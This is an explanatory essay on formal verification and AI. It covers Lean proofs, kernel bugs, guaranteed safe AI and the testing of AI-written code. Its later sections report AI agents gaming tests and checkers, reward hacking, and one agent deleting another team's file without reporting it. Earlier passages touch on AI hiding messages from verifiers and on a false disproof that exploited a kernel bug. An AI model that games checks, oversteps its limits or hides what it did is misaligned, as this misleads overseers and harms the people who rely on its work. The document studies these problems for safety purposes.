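*Does the Lean statement match the claim?* Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the statement, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces it. For every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so −2(*n* + 1) covers exactly the trivial zeros. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there,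 although Lean assigns it a value. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted all this.

Buzzard describes a much harder case, a Lean proof announced by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A wrong definition could easily leave a real group off the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

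*Does the code compile?* Compiling a proof can require a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and all got the same export file, a raw copy of the finished proof object.

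A Lean file can redefine symbols so that a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis means something easier. A tool called comparator guards against this. Someone first writes a short "challenge" file containing the trusted statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. It then checks that the exported theorem is exactly the one in the challenge and that its proof uses only permitted axioms. The communities wrote a challenge that imports only Mathlib, and both comparator and a second, independent tool found that the submitted theorem matched it.

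*Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?* Several separately written checkers accepted the export, which is about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland's runs took 28 minutes with nanoda, a checker written in Rust, and just over three minutes with a newer one called con-leche. No checker found an error, though some runs failed at first for harmless reasons. An older version of con-leche could not process the proof because it did not support one kind of definition in it. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

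The communities therefore certified the proof as correct. On the day of that proof's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a human-written proof of the same hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

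### What can still go wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep applying one rule, halving the number if it is even and otherwise tripling it and adding 1, you always reach 1.

De Moura's postmortem traces this to a missing check. When a user defines a new type in terms of others, the kernel has to check every part of the definition. In one complicated case it dropped some parts before checking them, so an invalid part could get through. A user could exploit this to prove `False`, from which every other statement follows. The Lean developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report.

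Lean's ordinary input checks would have caught the invalid definition, but the disproof bypassed them and sent the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura rejects the suggestion that Lean should forbid bypassing the checks, because an attacker could tamper with the compiled files anyway. The kernel therefore has to withstand such input by itself. Honest proofs also bypass the checks. Maier notes that some of the Riemann code does so, which leaves the kernels as its only safeguard.

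Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic, uses this to question the value of extra checkers. Paulson knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only for it to break down too. Two days later de Moura had counterexamples. An OpenAI cybersecurity system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. However, these mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, and nobody had submitted a proof that used them.

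Nanoda had wrongly accepted the Collatz disproof because of a separate bug, which its developers had already fixed. Two unrelated bugs would rarely let the same wrong proof through by accident, but the disproof was built so that the part Lean's kernel skipped was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Independent checkers therefore protect much less well against a producer that searches for bugs than against one that makes honest mistakes. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

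AI agents might exploit a bug in proof-checking software because it is easier than finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had not seen an agent do this in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. The Lean Language Reference more cautiously classes all unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious.

The software around the kernel can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean 4.33.1 show its check marks beside a fake proof a few lines long. Alpöge's code was compiled with the same version, but this does not undermine his result, because nanoda and the other checkers worked directly from the exported proof and did not rely on those check marks.

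The best remedy so far is a checker that has itself been proved consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes one called con-leche. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, there are objects in set theory that behave as those definitions and proofs require. No objects can make `False` true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`, whether through a flaw in the design of Lean's logic or a programming mistake in con-leche.

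The two remaining assumptions are that set theory is consistent, which nearly all of mathematics already takes for granted, and that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program does not introduce an error. To reduce the risk of a compiler error, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The verification is also somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A bug in the kernel would matter only if checking that proof happened to trigger it.

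Size is the next difficulty. De Moura knows of one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries of over a billion. The current method of exporting and rechecking everything cannot handle that scale.

### Correct but not understood

When Alpöge released his proof, nobody could explain it from beginning to end. Maier reports that Alpöge openly says he has not yet mastered large parts of it. He expects people to simplify it enormously and plans a proper write-up.

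Many mathematicians want a proof to show them why a statement is true, not just that it is, and to give them ideas they can reuse elsewhere. Torres collects several reactions along these lines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand, but wrote that 17 million lines of Lean would not satisfy mathematicians and that distilling the ideas would take years. Tao ranked three results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean.

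Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He does not think he knows that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. The comparison with authority is only partly fair, because anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can download Sutherland's files and repeat the con-leche check in minutes, whereas nobody can rerun an expert's judgement. But most people who repeat the check will not have read con-leche's code or its proof, so they still rely on those who have.

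Hales instead values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability" in support of science. A machine-checked proof provides both, whether or not anyone can follow it.

How much the missing explanation matters depends on what someone wants to do with the proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding the proof. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. It does not cover the many other L-functions for which mathematicians expect a similar result, and extending it to them would take a person or AI who knows which ideas make it work.

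In projects led by people, the explanation usually comes first. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the "blueprint" for a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, a map of all the statements and how they depend on one another. Volunteers used it to choose which pieces to prove. For the Riemann proof, readers have to draw the map afterwards. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an early attempt, which divides the argument into three stages:

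1. Number theory gives an upper bound on certain sums over the primes up to *x*. The bound is only slightly larger than √*x*, and it holds throughout long ranges of *x* that occur arbitrarily far out.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above 1/2, it would leave a trace in these sums that the bound rules out. So there is no such zero.
3. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2. Since none lie to the right of the line, none lie to the left, and all of them must be on it.

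Lean checked the second and third stages separately, with the bound as an explicit assumption. Those stages use well-understood methods, so a number theorist can already follow how the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis. Proving the bound is the hard part, and the map only outlines how the proof reaches it.

### Proofs about programs

A proof assistant can also check theorems about software. *Anatomy of a Lean Proof for Software Engineers* (2026) divides such work into a specification, an implementation and a proof that the implementation meets the specification.

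For a long time, proving software correct took too much work for nearly all programs. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written in the language C into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy proved that the translated program behaves as the original C code requires, and in 2009 he estimated that the work had taken about three person-years. In the same year, a team in Australia completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, do what their specification requires. The proof was around 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including time spent on tools that other projects could reuse.

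In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with millions of random programs and found errors in every one. In CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, the errors were all in parts the proof did not cover.

AI has sharply reduced the labour of such proofs. Breitner first asked Claude for a new kind of checker on 30 July 2026. He abandoned that design after a few weeks, but by 15 October con-leche was finished, proved consistent and included with Lean. Con-leche is much smaller than an operating system, so the two efforts are not directly comparable, but eleven weeks with one main supervisor would have been very fast for a proof of this kind in 2009.

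People still need to check exactly what was proved about a verified program. In his slides for a March talk, *Lean* (2026), de Moura said that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used data-compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct "for every possible input". His slides for a May talk, also titled *Lean* (2026), show the theorem itself. It states that if the data is smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte), compressing it at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original.

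This guarantee is valuable because a compression program that corrupts files is worse than none. But the theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller, so two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also does not show that other programs can read the compressed files. Evidence for properties like these has to come from tests or further theorems, and the AI's version also passed zlib's test suite.

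Sometimes the proof is about a model of the program. Amazon Web Services uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a version written in Lean, then run it and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proofs apply only to the Lean version, so the engineers rely on testing to show that the production code behaves the same way.

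Another approach is to verify the machine instructions that the processor runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that two security companies produced with frontier AI models and expert guidance. The proof covers everything one Linux program does from start to finish, including in the code it takes from the standard C library. A bug in the compiler cannot invalidate the result, because the proof is about the compiler's output. The companies still have to assume that their mathematical description of the instructions matches what a real processor does.

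## Applying proof to the physical world

Like the proof about machine instructions, every proof about a physical system depends on the assumption that a description matches the real thing. Engineers write a *model*, a set of equations or rules meant to describe the system, and prove theorems about it. No proof can show that the model fits the world, because the evidence for that comes from measurement.

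### A proof about a water heater

Suppose an electric heater warms a tank of water that must never go above 80°C. Every ten seconds a controller reads a temperature sensor. It turns the heater on for the next ten seconds if the reading is 75°C or lower, and off if the reading is higher. The engineers make three assumptions:

- The heater warms the water by at most 0.4°C per second.
- The water does not get warmer while the heater is off.
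- The sensor is exact.

They can then prove that water which starts at 79°C or below never goes above 79°C. If a reading is 75°C or lower, the water gains at most 4°C before the next reading, so it reaches at most 79°C. If the reading is higher, the heater stays off and the water gets no warmer. The same argument applies to every later interval, and a proof assistant could check it in a moment.

A year later the sensor has drifted and reads 3°C too low. Water at 78°C now gives a reading of 75°C, so the heater comes on and the water can reach 82°C. The theorem is still true, and a kernel would accept its proof again, but one of the assumptions no longer holds for this tank.

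The engineers can instead prove a theorem that allows for sensor error. If the sensor may be wrong by up to *e* degrees and the controller switches at a reading of *c*, the water never goes above *c* + *e* + 4. Lowering *c* to 70 keeps the tank safe for any error up to 6°C, although the water will often be cooler than it needs to be. Somebody has to test the sensors to find out whether the error stays within 6°C.

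### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using proofs of this kind to make powerful AI systems safe. Testers can find examples of unsafe behaviour, but they can't show that there are no others. OpenAI had spent months testing ChatGPT before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. The proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. For the tank, it consists of the assumptions about the heater, the water and the sensor.
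- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, such as a temperature of 80°C or less.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Nobody has to understand how the AI works internally, because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 means there is no world model, a black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model that experts have fully audited is at level 3. At level 5 the guarantee holds in every possible world, so no world model is needed. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. A single system can combine levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Since nobody can predict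 exactly what a person will do, the model can include a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show the system is safe for all of them.

The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the AI's plan is proved safe in the model for *n* steps, it is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof does not reduce ε, which people have to estimate from observations.

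### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such proofs will protect anyone from the most serious AI threats in the near future. He gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the onboard software. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk.

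Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be useful without being exact if it is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows for everything the real system can do, and possibly for some things it can't. For example, a model can allow for a sensor error of up to 6°C, provided the real error is never larger. Ammann also rejects Dickson's suggestion that supporters mostly expect failure rates of zero, since a proof can instead establish that the chance of failure is at most 1%.

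Over-approximation is much harder in biology. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also have to measure the body's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

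Ammann's alternative is to check only whether the virus can enter a human cell. Researchers would model how each protein encoded by the virus interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Even this test needs reliable predictions about a very large number of protein pairs. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology needed for proofs about DNA is "wildly past the state of the art". The test would also miss other routes to harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

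Ammann also suggests a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a simpler backup controller when they don't match. In one design, the proof only has to cover the next couple of steps and show that the backup could still bring the system to safety. The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, and the monitor checks whether they still hold. This answers a comment on Ammann's post, which objects that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". In the water tank example, a second thermometer could reveal the drift. A monitor that used only the drifting sensor might not detect it, because the readings would still look normal.

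Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Another commenter on the same post asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for uses such as power grids and supply chains. An advanced AI might also hide messages in its answers. To prevent this, Ammann would accept only answers proved to be correct and unique. The AI could then only give the one right answer or decline, and that choice conveys at most one bit of information. This rule would exclude tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a company's strategy.

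Dickson also asks how the buyer of a machine could know that it matches the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes. Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would still need reasons to trust the hardware.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more broadly that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous plan has to work only once, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that people can examine them. That is a good reason to build such models, but it does not show that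 the resulting guarantees will be strong enough.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In April 2025, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that nine teams would develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees.

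The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI to software tools for modelling and proof.

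In 2026 it also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical systems controlled by software, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million. The first-round projects on physical systems, including one that is building mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end. Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple is an adviser.

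The programme originally planned to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In the programme's revised thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. Power grids and medical devices remain possible later applications, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

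ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they don't show that Dickson was right about physical systems, though they do postpone the test. Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems well before it helped with modelling the world. Ammann's thesis partly reflects this concern, since she writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

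### Checking a proposed law against theory

Scientists can also use proof for a narrower purpose, to check whether a formula that fits their data follows from laws they already accept. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that do this.

AI-Descartes first searches for formulas that fit the data. It then uses a theorem prover to compare them with a *background theory*, a set of axioms supplied by people. Each formula gets one score for its error on the data and another for how far its predictions are from those of a formula that follows from the axioms. A formula that fits the data only by matching random errors should get a poor second score.

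AI-Hilbert uses the axioms while it constructs the formula. It can handle only polynomials and some ratios of polynomials, but it produces a certificate that anyone can check. For example, suppose a car accelerates from rest at a constant rate *a*. After time *t*, its speed is *v* and it has travelled a distance *s*. The axioms are *v* − *at* = 0 and *vt* − 2*s* = 0. If researchers have measured *a*, *v* and *s* but not *t*, they might propose the law *v*² = 2*as*. A certificate for it is

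*v*² − 2*as* = *v*(*v* − *at*) + *a*(*vt* − 2*s*)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the equation. Both brackets are zero according to the axioms, so *v*² − 2*as* must be zero too.

The certificate shows that the law follows from the axioms, but the axioms may be wrong. Over a long enough distance, *v*² = 2*as* gives a speed greater than the speed of light, because the axioms leave out relativity. So a formula that conflicts with the axioms might be a mistake or a discovery. AI-Descartes can help by comparing rival sets of axioms with the data. When the axioms are incomplete or contradict one another, AI-Hilbert can report that a formula follows from them only approximately.

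With both systems, people have to write the axioms and decide what a conflict means. Cornelio and colleagues say the systems apply only to certain kinds of problem in the physical sciences. A general version would need axioms that scientists agree on, but even physics has no such set, because quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other.

### Writing scientific arguments in Lean

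*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes a method in which people approve the assumptions for each question separately. An AI agent receives a question in ordinary language, proposes a model and writes a proof in Lean. Once Lean accepts the proof, a scientist reads the assumptions and the conclusion. If the scientist rejects any of them, the agent has to revise its work.

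They tried this on four questions, using one agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and another based on GPT-6.1 Sol. All eight attempts ended with a proof that both Lean and the scientist accepted. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and the scientist had to read between 16 and 97 of those lines.

One question was how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90°C to 60°C. Both agents assumed a room at 20°C and a rate of heat loss proportional to the difference in temperature, which falls from 70°C to 40°C. The time is then

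(*C*/*G*) ln(70/40)

Here *C* is the heat needed to warm the cup and coffee by one degree, and *G* is the heat lost per second for each degree of temperature difference. The Claude agent ignored the heat stored in the mug and estimated about 22 minutes. The GPT agent included the mug, made different assumptions about its size and heat loss, and got 30 to 32 minutes. Lean accepted both proofs because each result follows from its own assumptions. Someone would have to time a particular cup as it cools to learn which estimate is closer for that cup.

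Agreement between the agents can also be misleading. In another question, someone draws ten balls from a box of 50, and all ten are black. In similar boxes, an average of 75% of the balls are black, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Both agents calculated a chance of 313/384, or about 82%, that the next ball is black. But many distributions have that mean and standard deviation, and the agents' agreement is no evidence that the one they both chose was a good choice.

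The assumptions mattered even more when the agents estimated the number of fish in a lake from simulated surveys. The Claude agent's estimate ranged from about 2,800 to 17,000, depending on how easy it assumed the fish were to detect.

With this method, a scientist has much less to read but needs to know Lean and to recognise a bad assumption. Medvedev and colleagues suggest that experts could build databases of approved assumptions, but did not measure how often scientists approve wrong assumptions.

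### What scientists can formalise today

Cornelio and colleagues contrast physics, where many theories are already mathematical, with biology, where theories are less formal and depend more on context. Medicine relies on statistics and on disease definitions that change over time. In *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, Cory-Wright concludes that no single framework can verify every scientific claim. But each field has some claims that a computer can check.

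| Field | Formalisable today | Not formalisable today |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and engineering | Under the stated assumptions, the water stays at or below 80°C | This tank will never overheat |
| Biology | This DNA contains none of the sequences on a given list | This DNA is harmless |
| Medicine | In these trial data, the chosen test gives a significant difference | This patient should take the drug |
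| Society | In this economic model, a higher tax reduces spending | This photograph is misinformation |

The claims that can be formalised concern a stated model, a fixed list or a particular set of data, while the others depend on facts that nobody has fully described or words that nobody has defined precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so checking its authenticity is not enough.

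Ammann's thesis suggests checking whether models of subjects such as climate, epidemics and the economy are consistent, since proving them correct may not be feasible. Such a check could show that the healthy, infected and recovered groups in an epidemic model don't add up to the whole population. Researchers would still have to estimate the model's infection rate from data, and the check could not show whether their estimate is right.

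## Testing software that an AI wrote

Few programs come with a machine-checked proof. People test the rest by running them on a selection of inputs and comparing the results with what they expect.

Trying every input is rarely possible. The user guide for Prusti, a tool that verifies programs written in Rust, gives the example of a function whose only input is a 64-bit number. Testing all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs at one per nanosecond would take about 584.5 years. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue that a finite set of tests cannot distinguish correct code from code that is only plausible. This is true if "correct" means right on every input. But tests can still show that a program is unlikely to fail more often than a given rate, which is enough for many programs.

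### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of the inputs it will meet in use, and someone tests it on *n* inputs picked at random from that use. The chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ, which is about 5% when *pn* = 3. So if none of the *n* tests fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

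3/*n*

By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, 300 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, because a program with a higher rate would fail at least one of the 300 tests at least 95% of the time. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one of the 300 tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%. Once the AI has repaired the fault, the tester has to start counting again from zero because the program has changed.

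The rule assumes that the tester picks inputs at random from those the program will receive in real use. Suppose a website allows display names of 1 to 50 characters, and an AI writes a program that counts bytes instead of characters. In the most common encoding, an English letter takes up one byte and most Chinese characters take up three, so the program rejects any name with 17 or more of these Chinese characters. If the tester picks 300 names at random from the site's English-speaking users, every test may pass. The failure rate is then probably below 1% for those users, but it is 100% for users whose names have 17 or more of these Chinese characters.

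Even with perfectly representative inputs, the rule requires too much testing to show that some software is as reliable as it needs to be. Aviation regulators want the most catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342 years on a thousand machines. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about life-critical software in the early 1990s. Running the tests faster helps only if they still resemble real flights. Engineers therefore need other grounds for trusting such software, including proof and a simple design.

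### Choosing the tests

The simplest kind is the example test, in which somebody picks an input and writes down the right result. *Use tests as feedback*, a lesson for programmers who work with AI agents, lists useful cases for the display name:

- a name of 1 character succeeds
- a name of 50 characters succeeds
- an empty name fails
- a name of 51 characters fails
- an update to an existing valid profile still succeeds

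Example tests take little effort, and people who can't read the program can often read the tests. The lesson also advises running a new test before the AI fixes the fault, to check that it fails for the expected reason. A test that passes both before and after the fix has not detected the fault. But example tests cover only what their writer thought of. If the writer used only English letters, the program that counts bytes passes all five tests.

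A *property-based test* states a rule that should hold for every input, and software generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to look for an exception. Here the rule is that the program accepts names of 1 to 50 characters and rejects all others. If the generator uses characters from all the world's scripts, it will soon produce a name that the faulty program wrongly rejects. The method is useful for testing inputs that nobody would think to try, but the rule, like any specification, may leave something out.

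Sometimes nobody knows the right results in advance, for example when a program forecasts the weather. The tester can then run a second program on the same inputs and compare the results. The second program may be the previous version, or a slow but simple program that does the same job. A difference shows that at least one of them is wrong or that the task is ambiguous. Agreement doesn't show that both are right, because they can make the same mistake. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. On a million test inputs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two programs written by the same AI model probably share even more of their mistakes.

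Comparison can still expose errors that ordinary tests miss. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an AI has to write a *patch*, a change to the code meant to fix it, and the patch counts as correct if it passes certain tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) generated extra inputs to compare patches that had passed with the fixes that people had written. About 30% of these patches behaved differently from the human fix on some input. Many of the differences were harmless, but more than a quarter of the differing patches that the researchers inspected were certainly wrong.

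Testers can also check the tests by deliberately inserting faults into the program. Software makes a small change, such as replacing "at most 50" with "less than 50", and reruns the tests. The test with a name of exactly 50 characters now fails, which reveals the fault, but a set of tests that used only names of about 20 characters would miss it. If the tests catch 40 of 50 inserted faults, their false acceptance rate for such faults is 20%. Because the inserted faults are known, this is one of the few ways to measure that rate without a collection of real errors. But an AI's real mistakes may be harder to detect than small random changes. Some changes also aren't faults, and no test should fail because of them. For whole numbers, for example, "less than 51" means the same as "at most 50".

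Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that tests in open-source projects often exist to validate one particular change. Such tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

### When stricter checks reject code that passed

AI-written code can pass its tests and still be wrong. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues increased the number of tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, about 80-fold, and GPT-4's score fell from about 88% to 76%. Larger sets of tests find more errors, but the people who maintain a program also care about things nobody has written a test for.

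METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects whether they would accept 296 AI-written patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions were partly a matter of taste or chance. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

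Maintainers refused some of those patches over style or the project's own standards, and others because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. Even when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the AI systems' scores were still roughly half of what the automated tests gave them. Overly strict tests were rarer. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

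A maintainer may refuse code that works, so the refusal rate is not a false acceptance rate. The AI was also at a disadvantage because it had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. But METR made the review more lenient by telling maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models may do much better. A test score and a maintainer's approval probably still measure different things, so a team that needs code it can maintain for years has to check maintainability separately.

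### When an AI can keep trying

Even a strict check becomes less reliable with repeated attempts. If a check lets through only 1% of wrong programs, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent wrong attempts will pass.

Letting an AI retry until its program passes a check can make a pass much weaker evidence that the program is correct. Suppose an AI solves half of its tasks at the first attempt and can't solve the other half however many times it tries. The check accepts every correct program and 1% of wrong ones. If the AI has one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, 500 correct programs and about 5 wrong ones pass, so 99% of the accepted programs are correct. If the same AI has up to 100 attempts at each task, with the same check, 500 correct programs and about 317 wrong ones pass, so only 61% of the accepted programs are correct.

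Someone who sees only the accepted programs can't tell which are correct. In this example, a record of the failed attempts makes it easy, because 99% of the programs that passed at the first attempt are correct and all those that passed later are wrong. Real AI systems sometimes find a correct solution at the tenth attempt, so a late pass is weaker evidence of correctness than an early one, but it doesn't prove there is an error.

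Real attempts are seldom independent, which can lower or raise the risk that faulty code eventually passes. An AI that repeats the same mistake gets the same result each time, so extra attempts add little risk. But an AI that reads the error messages can change whatever made a test fail without fixing the underlying fault. GPT-5.2 did much the same with Lean's error messages when it translated textbook statements.

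For the same reason, the rule of three does not apply to tests the AI used while writing the program. The AI kept changing the program until it passed them all, so the program would pass all 300 however often it fails on other tests.

### How often AI agents cheat

The wrong programs discussed so far passed their tests by luck or through ordinary revision. An AI agent may also pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, it may write code that gives the right results for the test cases without solving the general problem.

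Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker publishes cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

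| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and the bottom are too large to be chance, but small differences mean little, since the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The 25 scenarios also don't represent any particular company's work, so a user of GPT-6.2 Astra may see more or fewer than eight cheats in every thousand tasks. Faisal says that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

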